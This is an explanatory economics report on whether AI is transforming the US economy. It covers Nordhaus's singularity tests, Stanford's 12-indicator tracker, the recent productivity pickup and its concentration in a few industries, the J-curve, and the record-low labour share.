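The mismeasurement test was a response to Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus reasoned that if statisticians overlooked improvements in the computers that airlines buy, the airlines would appear to produce more from the same inputs, and their measured TFP growth would speed up. He found no general speed-up of this kind among industries between 1987 and 2014.

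That check can't detect improvements in goods that consumers buy directly, but Nordhaus thought these purchases, worth about 2.5 per cent of GDP, were too small to matter. Even if the statistics understated their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year, he wrote, measured growth in the whole economy would be only 0.025 points too low. This looks like an arithmetic slip, since 10 per cent of 2.5 per cent is 0.25 points. An error of 0.25 points would be noticeable next to TFP growth of 1 per cent, although Nordhaus regarded the 10 points as an upper limit.

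For the demand test, Nordhaus looked at 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. If people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is improving fastest, average growth should rise. But the categories whose prices fell most took a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a shift towards the fastest-improving goods could not have led to a singularity, because if information goods improve by 10 per cent a year and consumers end up buying little else, growth approaches 10 per cent but does not exceed it.

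The dates a century away are the least reliable. A singularity would break the existing trend, so extending that trend can't show when one will come. Nordhaus called the projection of the capital share a primitive exercise. One commenter on the forum objected that the tests use little data from a fairly short period and an opinionated model of technological change. In the 2021 version, Nordhaus still concluded, tentatively, that the singularity was not near. He also presented the tests as a source of early warnings, but they can give such warnings only if someone keeps repeating them.

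### What the Stanford lab kept, dropped and added

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has done so since June 2026 with a set of 12 US indicators, first called the Takeoff Tracker and later the Transformation Tracker. Brynjolfsson and Trammell are on the team. The lab describes its subject as transformative change, but its research note on the project, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), equates "transformation" with explosive growth driven by AI. Ordinary readings are therefore weak evidence against a large change that unfolds more slowly.

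The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a rising share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because consistent, up-to-date estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also left out productivity growth missing from official accounts because it lacks regular data. It hopes to add this later through its GDP-B project, which estimates benefits that GDP leaves out.

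It dropped the capital-to-output ratio because the ratio could rise or fall. Companies may spend years building data centres before these add much to output, which would raise the ratio. Once machines do most of the work and keep improving, each unit of capital should yield more output, and the ratio should fall. Suppose that $400 worth of machines produces $100 worth of goods a year, and that the machines $400 can buy become 10 per cent more productive every year. Ten years later, $400 buys machines that produce about $260 worth of goods a year, and the ratio has fallen from 4 to about 1.5.

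Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise partly because he measured capital in efficiency units, so a machine that is twice as good counts as two. By that measure, the ratio in the example stays at 4. In his model, the ratio rises while capital is replacing labour but levels off once output becomes proportional to information capital. His equations therefore do not support an ever-faster rise up to the singularity, and the lab had good reason to leave the ratio out.

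Nordhaus wrote that real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerated. The lab expects them to rise, because capital becomes more productive and people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. In Nordhaus's model, output per unit of capital rises without limit, so the return on capital should rise too, as the lab expects.

The lab added real interest rates to its list of 12 indicators, which also includes output growth, labour productivity growth, energy consumption, electricity generation, three measures of information capital and two versions of a measure it calls the network-adjusted private capital share.

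### Following a dollar through the supply chain

An industry's own capital share covers only the last stage of production. The network-adjusted share also includes its suppliers, their suppliers and so on, so it measures how much of a dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital.

Take a baker who sells $100 worth of bread. The baker pays $60 for flour and $30 in wages, and the remaining $10 is a return on the ovens and the shop. Capital therefore receives a quarter of the $40 that the bakery itself adds. The miller, who grows the wheat as well, pays $15 of the $60 in wages and keeps $45 as a return on the mill and the tractors. Of the customer's $100, capital receives $10 at the bakery and $45 at the mill, so the network-adjusted share is 55 per cent:

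network-adjusted share = own capital income per dollar of sales + (spending on suppliers per dollar of sales × their network-adjusted share)

For the bread, this is 0.10 + (0.60 × 0.75) = 0.55. With several suppliers, the last term becomes a sum over all of them.

A capital share of 100 per cent would mean that no one along the chain was paid for work. If the product were a machine, machines could then make more machines without human labour, which the lab calls a full self-replication loop. This could happen in one chain of industries long before the capital share of the whole economy approached 100 per cent. The lab therefore tracks the share for electronics manufacturing and the highest share in any sector.

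The capital share includes all income that doesn't go to workers, whatever its source. A chip maker that raised its prices during a shortage would have a higher capital share without having automated anything. Economists would therefore need to check any rise against employment and output in the same industry.

### How the lab turns data into a reading

Most economic series go up and down from year to year, so the lab needs a rule for deciding when a value is unusual. It starts by describing each indicator's past as a straight line plus deviations from it:

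indicator = starting level + (slope × time) + deviation

Deviations tend to persist, as when one weak year follows another, so the model lets each one depend on those before it as well as on a random shock. The lab then proceeds in four steps:

1. It estimates the line and the persistence of the deviations from data that typically begin in 1997 and end in 2019.
2. It uses these estimates to simulate an artificial history of the same period with new random shocks, and fits the model again to that history. Doing this many times shows how much the estimates could have differed by luck.
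3. For each artificial history, it takes the fitted line's value in 2010, holds it flat and simulates the years after 2019 around that level.
4. It compares the indicator's actual average over a year with the same average in all the simulations.

An indicator at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated values counts as strong evidence of transformation. One between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence, one between the 20th and 80th as neutral, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

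The lab first converts shares into logits, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)). Without this step, a simulation could produce a capital share above 100 per cent. The conversion also gives more weight to changes near 100 per cent, so a rise from 90 to 93 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 60 per cent.

The simulations allow for uncertainty about the line, but they still rely on 1997–2019 being a good guide to normal variation. That period contains only two US recessions and no shock like the COVID-19 pandemic. The inflation and higher interest rates that followed the pandemic could make later values look unusual even if AI had no effect.

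### The 12 readings

On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. None was contradictory.

| Indicator | Reading | What the lab observed |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| TFP growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break from recent levels |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
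| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector | Neutral | Flat, and below its peak earlier this century |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral | Fluctuating around its historical average |
| Real interest rate, ten-year | Mild | Elevated, but not decisively outside the historical range |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at levels last seen in the early 2000s |
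| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild | Recovered since the pandemic and rising |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong | Still on its long upward trend |

In its research note, last updated on 10 August, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong for May. The only rating that changed was the real interest rate's, which went from neutral to mild. The lab kept exactly the same comment on it, so the rate had probably just crossed the 80th percentile. The lab has promised a working paper with more detail on the method. It concludes that the indicators provide "no decisive evidence of transformation", and it cautioned on its June page that even readings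 consistent with a takeoff do not prove that one is coming.

The measures of output and productivity, which are closest to what people mean by a transformed economy, are all neutral. The raised readings are for how businesses invest, who receives the income, electricity generation and borrowing costs. Investment might well change first if AI were about to transform the economy, but an investment boom that ended in disappointment would look the same at this stage. Information-processing equipment made up a similar share of business equipment in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and explosive growth did not follow.

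The lab measures all three information capital shares at current cost, meaning what it would cost to replace the assets today. An increase in chip prices therefore raises the share of computing equipment even if companies own no more of it.

The network-adjusted capital share for electronics is more informative, because electronics factories make the machines that AI runs on, and a self-replicating loop would have to include them. This share is the part of each dollar that goes to capital along the factories' supply chains. It has stayed flat while the capital share of the whole economy has risen. The economy-wide rise therefore does not seem to come from machines taking over the production of machines.

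Energy use is worth tracking because rapid automation would require many more machines, which would probably need a lot of power even if each became more efficient. Electricity use should rise before total energy use, because data centres run on electricity, while much other energy use is fuel for vehicles and heating. The July readings fit that order, but electric cars or a hot summer could also explain a slight rise in electricity generation.

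If energy use did not grow, that would not rule out a transformation either. Nordhaus calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a 1940s computer. He concluded that greater efficiency could, in principle, keep energy from limiting growth.

### Chance, overlap and old trends

If the 12 indicators were independent and only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, an average of about 2.4 would be above the 80th percentile by chance, and 0.6 above the 95th. In July, six were above the 80th percentile and two were above the 95th. Under those assumptions, six or more would be above the 80th percentile only about 2 per cent of the time.

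The 12 indicators are not independent. Faster TFP growth normally raises both labour productivity growth and output growth, and electricity generation is closely tied to energy use. A jump in software investment raises both software's share of intellectual property and intellectual property's share of business assets. If the indicators were six pairs, and the two in each pair always moved together, six or more would be raised by chance about 10 per cent of the time. The true probability depends on how the indicators are actually correlated.

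The 2010 baseline is a bigger problem. A share that was 40 per cent in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997 would be 44.8 per cent in 2026, exactly on its old trend. If 95 per cent of the simulations around the flat 40 per cent level end up below 43 per cent, the lab's rule would count this as strong evidence of transformation, even though the share has risen at the same rate for almost 30 years.

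The lab chose a flat baseline because extending the decline of an indicator that was falling before 2020 would set a very low bar, which the indicator could clear just by falling more slowly. With a flat baseline, it has to climb back first. The lab also wants to count a trend's persistence as evidence, along with any gain an indicator made between 2010 and 2019 and has kept since.

That choice makes sense if AI is the latest stage of a long process in which computers and software replace labour. In Nordhaus's model of such a process, the capital share rises for decades before growth explodes. The choice is less helpful for finding out what has changed since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Both indicators with strong readings were already rising before then, and the lab describes each as continuing its historical trend. Some of the mild readings may be more informative because they involve a change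 of direction. But the indicator for information-processing equipment stopped falling around 2015, well before generative AI could have caused the change.

Percentiles also measure only how unusual a value is compared with the past. Choosing between the two paths requires the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the value is on one path relative to the other. The capital share could easily keep rising by half a point a year on either path, so its strong reading does little to distinguish them.

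The tracker's productivity thresholds would probably catch a very large change but could miss a moderate one. If TFP growth averaged 1 per cent a year and typically varied by one percentage point around that average, the threshold would be about 1.8 per cent for mild evidence and about 2.6 per cent for strong evidence. TFP growth at the start of 2030 would then count as neutral in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario (1.2 per cent), mild evidence in the substantial one (2.3 per cent) and strong evidence in the extreme one (7.3 per cent). The economy could therefore be growing faster than in the best year of the dot-com boom while the TFP indicator showed only mild evidence.

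The speed at which the capital share rises would be a more useful indicator than its level. In the same scenarios, capital's share of income rises by about one percentage point a year in the substantial case and almost four in the extreme case. Either rate would be noticeably faster than the half point a year that Nordhaus measured before generative AI existed.

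## The recent pickup in US productivity

US businesses have been raising output per hour noticeably faster than they did in the 2010s, although the Stanford tracker rates productivity growth as neutral. The main official figures cover the nonfarm business sector, which excludes farms and government. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December.

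| Period | Growth in output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Early 1947 to late 2026 | 2.2 |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

The figure for 1995–2004 comes from Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026). Growth since 2019 is only slightly above the average since 1947, so the pickup has so far only returned growth to about its long-run rate after an unusually slow decade. Even so, if productivity had kept growing at the earlier pace of 1.5 per cent a year, output per hour would now be about 5 per cent lower.

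The latest quarter's growth, which news reports usually lead with, is a poor guide to the pickup. It was 4.9 per cent, the highest since 2020, but that is a yearly rate the bureau scales up from one quarter's growth. Output per hour rose by about 1.2 per cent in the three months. The scaling also magnifies small revisions. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6 per cent, and an upward revision of about 0.3 per cent to the quarter's output would account for most of the change to 4.9. Figures for older quarters change too. In March 2026, CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gave the official rate for the third quarter of 2025 as 5.2 per cent, which later revisions must have lowered, or 4.9 per cent would not be the highest since 2020.

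Output per hour at corporations outside finance rose by 5.0 per cent over the year, according to official figures. Several years of growth at that rate would exceed any past boom, but this is a first estimate, and the broader measure, which covers more businesses, grew less than half as fast.

A US Federal Reserve note (2026) proposes monitoring whether AI's effects stay concentrated in investment or start to transform employment and productivity. In July, it found limited signs of a broad transformation. Total factor productivity (TFP) would be the better test because it excludes the contribution of extra equipment. But the joint official accounts end in 2024, and they show slightly slower TFP growth from 2021 to 2024 than the average since 1997.

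Syverson nevertheless finds the same pattern in TFP as in labour productivity. The two findings are compatible because he compares recent growth with the 2010s, whereas the average since 1997 includes most of the computer boom. Measuring from 2021 probably makes growth look too slow, because the pandemic had temporarily inflated measured productivity. This was partly because many low-paid service workers lost their jobs and no longer pulled down the average.

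### When the pickup began

Syverson dates the faster growth to the middle of 2022, when the distortions of the pandemic had passed. Output per hour has since grown by about 2.2 per cent a year. AI could hardly have started the acceleration, because ChatGPT did not appear until that November and businesses were then spending very little on AI compared with the size of the economy.

The official averages support him. Output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from the end of 2019, and at about the same rate from mid-2022, so it must also have grown by roughly 2 per cent a year between those dates. Most of the improvement on the 2010s was therefore in place before generative AI reached the public. Growth since then has not followed the spread of AI either. It slowed from 3.0 per cent in 2024 to 2.2 per cent in 2025, according to the official estimates in March, although many more firms used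 AI in 2025.

The pickup is also larger than the models predict. Even in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises TFP by only 0.7 per cent in total by the start of 2027, while output per hour is already 5 per cent above its old path. Investment in data centres could also raise output per hour, but it would have to add several times 0.7 per cent to close the gap.

Economists have several other explanations. Syverson points to the unusually large number of people who changed jobs or started businesses as the pandemic eased, which may have moved workers to more productive firms. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes most of the pickup to a decade of older automation, capital spending and cost discipline (Roytburg 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Firms that hired too many people after the pandemic could cut back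 without losing much output.

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times found little sign of the pickup in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). Firms in those countries can buy the same AI systems, so if the technology alone explained the US gains, productivity should have risen there too, unless American firms have been much quicker to use it. Burn-Murdoch also dates the start of the US pickup to 2022, when interest rates rose and technology companies stopped expanding their payrolls.

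Federal Reserve staff reached a similar conclusion in November in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judge that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms either don't use AI or don't use it intensively. The views are their own, not the central bank's, and they did most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

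Even so, AI may be contributing now. Syverson writes that by 2025, investment in AI infrastructure was "unmissable" even in the national statistics, and businesses were adopting AI tools faster. Whatever started the acceleration may have faded since, and AI may have taken its place. The longer the faster growth lasts, the more plausible he finds AI as a cause.

Comparisons between industries provide the best evidence for this view. In February 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City compared industries' productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025 with the share of firms in each that reported using AI. Productivity grew about 2 percentage points faster in industries where this share was 10 percentage points higher. But AI use accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in growth between industries, and well-run, fast-growing industries may simply have been the first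 to try AI.

In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) tried to estimate AI's effect on productivity using the government's industry data. The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so they had to infer its presence. In their main model, AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but this result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became pervasive. The same question of timing makes the national figures hard to interpret.

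### How much comes from the information sector

Hulten's theorem limits how much the software industry can add to US productivity by itself, so the spread of gains across industries is a better test of whether AI is transforming the economy than their total. If it is, productivity should also rise in industries that buy AI, such as banking and health care.

The information sector includes publishers (of software as well as books), broadcasters, telecommunications companies and data processing firms. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, calculates that output per worker rose by 13.70 per cent in this sector between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, compared with 2.17 per cent in the whole economy. The averages for 2010–2026 were 7.68 per cent in the sector and 1.22 per cent in the whole economy.

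The same data give a rough weight for the sector. It has 1.8 per cent of all workers, and in early 2024 each produced about $585,000 of output a year, compared with $143,000 in the whole economy. Its share of output is therefore about 7 per cent:

1.8% × ($585,000 ÷ $143,000) ≈ 7%

The sector's contribution to growth is approximately this share multiplied by its own productivity growth:

| Growth in output per worker | 2010–2026 average | Year to mid-2026 |
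|---|---|---|
| Information sector (%) | 7.7 | 13.7 |
| Whole economy (%) | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Contribution of the information sector (points) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Implied growth in the rest of the economy (%) | 0.7 | 1.3 |

By this calculation, a sector with less than 2 per cent of workers accounted for almost half of US productivity growth and a little over 40 per cent of its increase over the long-run average. The rest of the increase came from other sectors, where productivity growth nearly doubled but was still slow.

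The 7 per cent weight is probably too high, because these output figures use the prices of an earlier year and information services have since become relatively cheaper. With a weight of 5 per cent, the sector would account for about a third of both the growth and the increase. At either weight, the information sector's productivity would have to grow by more than 50 per cent a year to bring the national rate to 5 per cent by itself, if productivity in the rest of the economy kept growing by 1.3 per cent a year.

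Human Resources Director finds that the sector's output rose by 35 per cent between the end of 2022 and mid-2026 while its employment fell by 10 per cent. Output per job therefore rose by 50 per cent, whereas it would have risen by 35 per cent if employment had stayed the same. AI may have let companies manage with fewer people, but some were also correcting for over-hiring during the pandemic.

The pattern is similar in a wider group of industries. Eric Basmajian of the research firm EPB Research combined information, professional services and finance, the three sectors that use AI most. Their output per worker has grown by about 5 per cent a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2 per cent between 2005 and 2022. In the rest of the private economy, the rate rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Since the three sectors produce about a quarter of private output, they account for roughly two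 thirds of the acceleration, though they have only about 15 per cent of the jobs.

### Where the 83 per cent figure comes from

A widely repeated claim is that 12 of 64 American industries produced 83 per cent of productivity growth. It comes from a Morgan Stanley research note of 6 November 2026, summarised in 财联社's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a Chinese digest of bank research. The bank grouped the 12 industries by their high exposure to AI, not by their productivity growth. It found that they contributed 2.0 of the 2.4 percentage points by which output per employee grew in the year to mid-2026.

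The twelve industries are less than a fifth of the 64 by number, but they account for a larger share of the economy. Their output per employee rose by 6.8 per cent, so they must make up about 29 per cent of the economy to have contributed 2.0 points. Output per employee rose by 0.8 per cent in industries with medium exposure and fell by 0.7 per cent in those with low exposure.

The bank attributes the acceleration in the exposed industries largely to output connected with building AI infrastructure, more than to firms using AI in their own work. It warns against crediting the national pickup to AI making businesses more efficient. Many of the exposed industries supply goods or services for the AI boom. When a data processing firm rents out more computing power, its measured productivity rises even if none of its customers has found a good use for that power yet.

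Comparing the figures with those of a year earlier makes the concentration more striking:

| Contribution to growth in output per employee (points) | Year to mid-2025 | Year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highly exposed industries | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| All other industries | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.4 |

An earlier Morgan Stanley note, which Fortune (2026) reported in April, attributed 1.7 of the 2.4 percentage points of productivity growth in 2025 to the quarter of industries most exposed to AI, up from 0.7 points a year before. Total growth was the same in both years, so the exposed industries' larger contribution only made up for weakness elsewhere. The gains have become narrower, whereas economists would expect them to broaden once AI began to spread through the economy.

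### Industries that gained without AI

The Kansas City Fed measured how widely productivity growth was spread across industries by ranking them from the lowest contribution to the highest and adding up the contributions in that order. It did not sort industries by their exposure to AI. Suppose five industries of equal size contribute −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 points. The running total is −0.3, −0.4, −0.3, 0 and 1.0. It gets back to zero only after four industries, so the fifth accounts for all the net growth.

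In the actual data for mid-2022 to mid-2025, the running total stayed below zero until the ranking had covered about 64 per cent of the economy. The other 36 per cent therefore produced all of the net gain. Total growth was about 2.5 per cent a year, more than twice the 1.2 per cent of the 2010s on the same measure, but less evenly spread.

Retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate contributed most to productivity growth. All four had also led in the 2010s, and their contributions nearly doubled on average. Within professional services, the gains were concentrated in computer systems design and a miscellaneous group of business services. Within information, they shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications to data processing and publishing. Those changes are quite consistent with an effect from AI, but the gains in retail and real estate are harder to attribute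 to it.

This is why the link between AI and productivity weakens once economists take account of each industry's size. AI use explained less than 3 per cent of the differences between industries in how much their contributions to national growth had increased. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information sector, for instance, although manufacturers reported using AI less. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics, with different output data, finds that manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year since 2019.)

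Syverson ran a similar test over a longer period. He took each sector's contribution to productivity growth in 2019–2025, subtracted its contribution in 2007–2019 and compared the difference with the sector's AI use in 2025. Contributions tended to rise more in sectors that used more AI, but the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail largely explains why the link was weak, because it had a big productivity gain and uses little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles. Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector puts him on "thin statistical ice". Retail also belongs in the test because a big gain in a sector that uses little AI is evidence that something else has been raising US productivity.

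### The computer boom of the 1990s

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for decades by then, but productivity growth did not accelerate until about 1995. *Why AI is raising worker productivity* recounts how Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, and others now apply the remark, known as the Solow paradox, to AI.

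The pickup in the 1990s was about as large as the recent one. Growth in output per hour rose by 0.9 percentage points between the first half of the 1990s and 1996–2001, according to estimates that Crafts reproduces. Since 2019 it has risen by 0.8 points, from 1.5 to 2.3 per cent. Growth averaged nearly 3 per cent over the whole boom, from 1995 to 2004. Syverson adds that other general purpose technologies have raised labour productivity by more than 2.5 per cent a year for a decade or longer, so the present rate is still below that of a typical technological boom.

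Many economists at first doubted that computers had helped anyone except the companies that made them. In *Does the "New Economy" Measure Up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), Robert Gordon argued that, after allowing for the strong business cycle, productivity growth had sped up mainly in the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. Chips were improving rapidly, which raised the measured output of the factories that made them. The same doubt now applies to AI infrastructure.

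The productivity gains of the late 1990s did spread to industries that used computers. *US Productivity Growth, 1995–2000* (2001), by the McKinsey Global Institute, traced nearly all of the net acceleration to six sectors, including retail and wholesale trade as well as two that made computers and chips. Kevin Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* (2002) found that productivity accelerated more in industries that had invested heavily in information technology before the boom than in others. By then, about seven years after the acceleration began and just before it started to fade, most economists had accepted that computers were an important cause.

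The McKinsey result suggests that concentration by itself should not be given too much weight. Six sectors were responsible for the early computer boom, yet few economists now doubt that computers were a general purpose technology. The Kansas City Fed also regards concentrated gains as common in the early years of a new technology. The 1990s boom went beyond computer manufacturing because some of the six sectors bought computers, and Stiroh could connect their gains to those purchases.

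AI hasn't yet passed that second test. Retail is again one of the largest contributors, but this time it reports little use of AI. Daco says that in the 1990s, cheaper software spread the gains from a few leading companies to the rest of the economy fairly quickly. He sees no guarantee that AI's gains will spread as quickly, because the current boom needs so much more capital.

A repeat of the 1990s productivity boom would also be gradual diffusion. Output per hour grew at nearly 3 per cent a year during the boom, a pace that doubles it in about 24 years. That is fast by American standards but far slower than an industrial revolution compressed into a decade. After 2004, growth fell back to about half that rate. Productivity growth would have to stay well above 3 per cent for several years, and do so in industries that mostly buy AI, to be strong evidence of transformative change.

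### The productivity J-curve

Productivity figures can be weak even when a new technology is working. This may be because the national accounts miss most of the value of training and reorganisation, so measured productivity first dips below its true level and later rises above it. This pattern is called the productivity J-curve because a graph of the error looks a little like the letter J.

Suppose an insurer has 100 employees who settle 1,000 claims a week. The insurer moves ten of them off claims for a year to redesign the work around AI. The remaining 90 settle 900 claims a week, so measured output per employee falls by 10 per cent. Nobody has become less productive, however, because the ten are building a better process that will last for years.

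In the second year the ten employees return to claims, and with the new process the 100 employees together settle 1,200 a week. Measured output per employee rises by a third from the first year, although it is only 20 per cent higher than before the project. Measured TFP is now too high as well, because the new process is a kind of capital that doesn't appear in the accounts, so its contribution to output is counted as TFP.

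The two errors work in opposite directions:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth − (uncounted investment as a share of output × its growth) + (uncounted capital's share of income × its growth)

If uncounted investment equals 2 per cent of output and grows by 30 per cent a year, it takes 0.6 points off measured growth. The capital that firms have already built through such investment might earn 1 per cent of income and grow by 10 per cent a year, which adds back only 0.1 points. The net error of half a point would hide most of a normal year's TFP growth. Later, the investment levels off while the capital keeps accumulating, and measured growth becomes too high instead of too low.

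Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that official figures could understate productivity for well over a decade with other technologies, and that the accumulated error could exceed 10 per cent. If the same is true of AI, disappointing figures in 2030 would still be compatible with it having large benefits.

The J-curve is a real problem, but economists who expect AI to transform the economy can also use it to explain away a decade of weak data. A useless technology would produce much the same data. To tell these cases apart, economists can look for the hidden investment directly, for example by asking firms how many hours their staff spend on training and on redesigning work. Firms that barely use AI can't have made much of this investment. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms barely use AI, so low adoption is currently a simpler explanation than the J-curve for AI's small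 effect on the national figures.

The J-curve also fits the pattern across industries poorly. It implies that measured productivity will be held down most where firms are reorganising around AI, but productivity has grown fastest in the industries that use AI most. Some of these, such as software publishing and data processing, also sell AI or the computing power it needs, and their booming sales could be hiding a dip. Banks and insurers mainly buy AI, so their productivity figures would be clearer evidence.

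## The record-low US labour share and the evidence on jobs

In the second quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.8 per cent of the value that nonfarm businesses produced, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The share fell again in the third quarter, to 52.7 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A sharp fall in the labour share is one of the expected signs of transformative change, but most of this decline happened long before ChatGPT.

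The US labour share peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960, according to Phillips (2026) in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. It was still 63.9 per cent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, but since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent. The share therefore fell by at least seven percentage points in about a decade, and by only a few more in the sixteen years since.

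The recent rate of decline is less certain. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) gives a share of 55.3 per cent for the start of 2025 and 53.6 per cent a year later, a fall of about 3 per cent. November data in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) show a fall of only 1.4 per cent over the same year, probably because the bureau had revised its figures. On the newer data, the share fell by 1.8 per cent, or about one percentage point, in the year to mid-2026. Figures for single quarters also change. In June, Scheid (2026) reported 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, half a percentage point above the later figure.

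### Why the published levels differ

The bureau divides what businesses pay for labour, including benefits, by the value of what they produce. The measure leaves out farms, government, non-profit organisations and the housing that homeowners provide for themselves, so it covers about 76 per cent of GDP. A self-employed plumber's income, for example, is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools. The bureau can't observe the split, so it assumes that she earns the same hourly pay as employees in her sector.

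News reports often call the result workers' share of GDP or of national income, but those are separate measures with different levels:

| Measure | Level (%) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, third quarter of 2026 | 52.7 | Nonfarm businesses, with estimated pay for the self-employed |
| Employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, third quarter of 2026 | 49.6 | The whole economy, without pay for the self-employed |
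| Starting point of the scenario model | 60.0 | A conventional round figure |

The second figure comes from Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). On that measure, 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of US income.

Two such measures can give different results for the same economy. In an imaginary town, a factory produces $60 of income and pays $36 of it to employees. A self-employed plumber earns $15, of which $9 is pay for her work. A school pays its teachers $15, and homeowners receive $10 in rent that they notionally pay themselves. On the bureau's method, labour receives $45 of the $75 that businesses produce, or 60 per cent. As a share of all income, employees' pay is $51 out of $100, or 51 per cent.

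The bureau measures the labour share differently from Korinek and colleagues, whose extreme scenario has it falling from 60 to 45 per cent. Comparing the bureau's 52.7 per cent with that scenario would wrongly suggest that the United States was already halfway there.

### Prices and pay in 2026

The arithmetic behind the share shows what moved it:

change in labour share ≈ growth in hourly pay − growth in output per hour − growth in output prices

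If a bakery's staff produce 2 per cent more bread an hour and the price of bread rises by 3 per cent, their hourly pay has to rise by about 5 per cent to keep their share constant. AI could lower the share by raising output per hour without raising pay to match. In the September data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which cover all private business including farms, productivity was not what changed:

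| Change (%) | 2024 | 2025 | Year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay and benefits | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Output per hour | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Output prices | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Approximate change in labour share | +0.4 | −0.1 | −3.3 |

The labour share rose slightly in 2024, when productivity grew fastest. It fell in the year to mid-2026 because pay growth slowed and prices rose much faster. The November revisions roughly halved the estimated decline, so the exact split between pay and prices may have changed too.

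The clearest case is the second quarter of 2026, when the labour share hit its record low. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, nonfarm output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0 per cent, while labour costs per unit of output rose at 1.3 per cent. Productivity grew at an unremarkable 1.4 per cent. Roytburg reports that Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon attributes that period's inflation to oil. Higher oil prices raise American oil producers' income immediately, while pay elsewhere takes time to catch up with the cost of living.

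In the third quarter, by contrast, productivity grew faster than pay, so labour costs per unit fell, but the labour share was only 0.1 points lower than in the previous quarter. If inflation was the main cause of the earlier fall, workers should win back some of the lost share as they negotiate new pay. If the share instead stayed near 52 or 53 per cent for several years after inflation subsided, that would need another explanation.

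Profits have risen along with prices. At corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output was 18.7 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, while labour cost per unit was 0.8 per cent lower. Roytburg reports record profit margins of 14.9 per cent of GDP in the second quarter. Greg Ip of the Wall Street Journal calculated a lower figure for the first quarter, 12.1 per cent of gross domestic income, which was still the highest since 1950, according to WSWS's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar* (2026). Companies are keeping more of what they earn, but high margins could come from cheaper production or from higher prices.

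### When automation lowers the labour share

In Nordhaus's model, better machines reduce workers' share of income only if the elasticity of substitution is above one. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that the standard growth model once assumed an elasticity of exactly one. That assumption fixes the shares of income going to capital and labour, however good the machines become.

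Suppose a clothing factory spends half its budget on machines that cut cloth and half on people who sew it. If the price of cutting halves relative to sewing, labour's share of costs falls to 33 per cent when the elasticity of substitution between the two is two, and rises to 59 per cent when it is 0.5.

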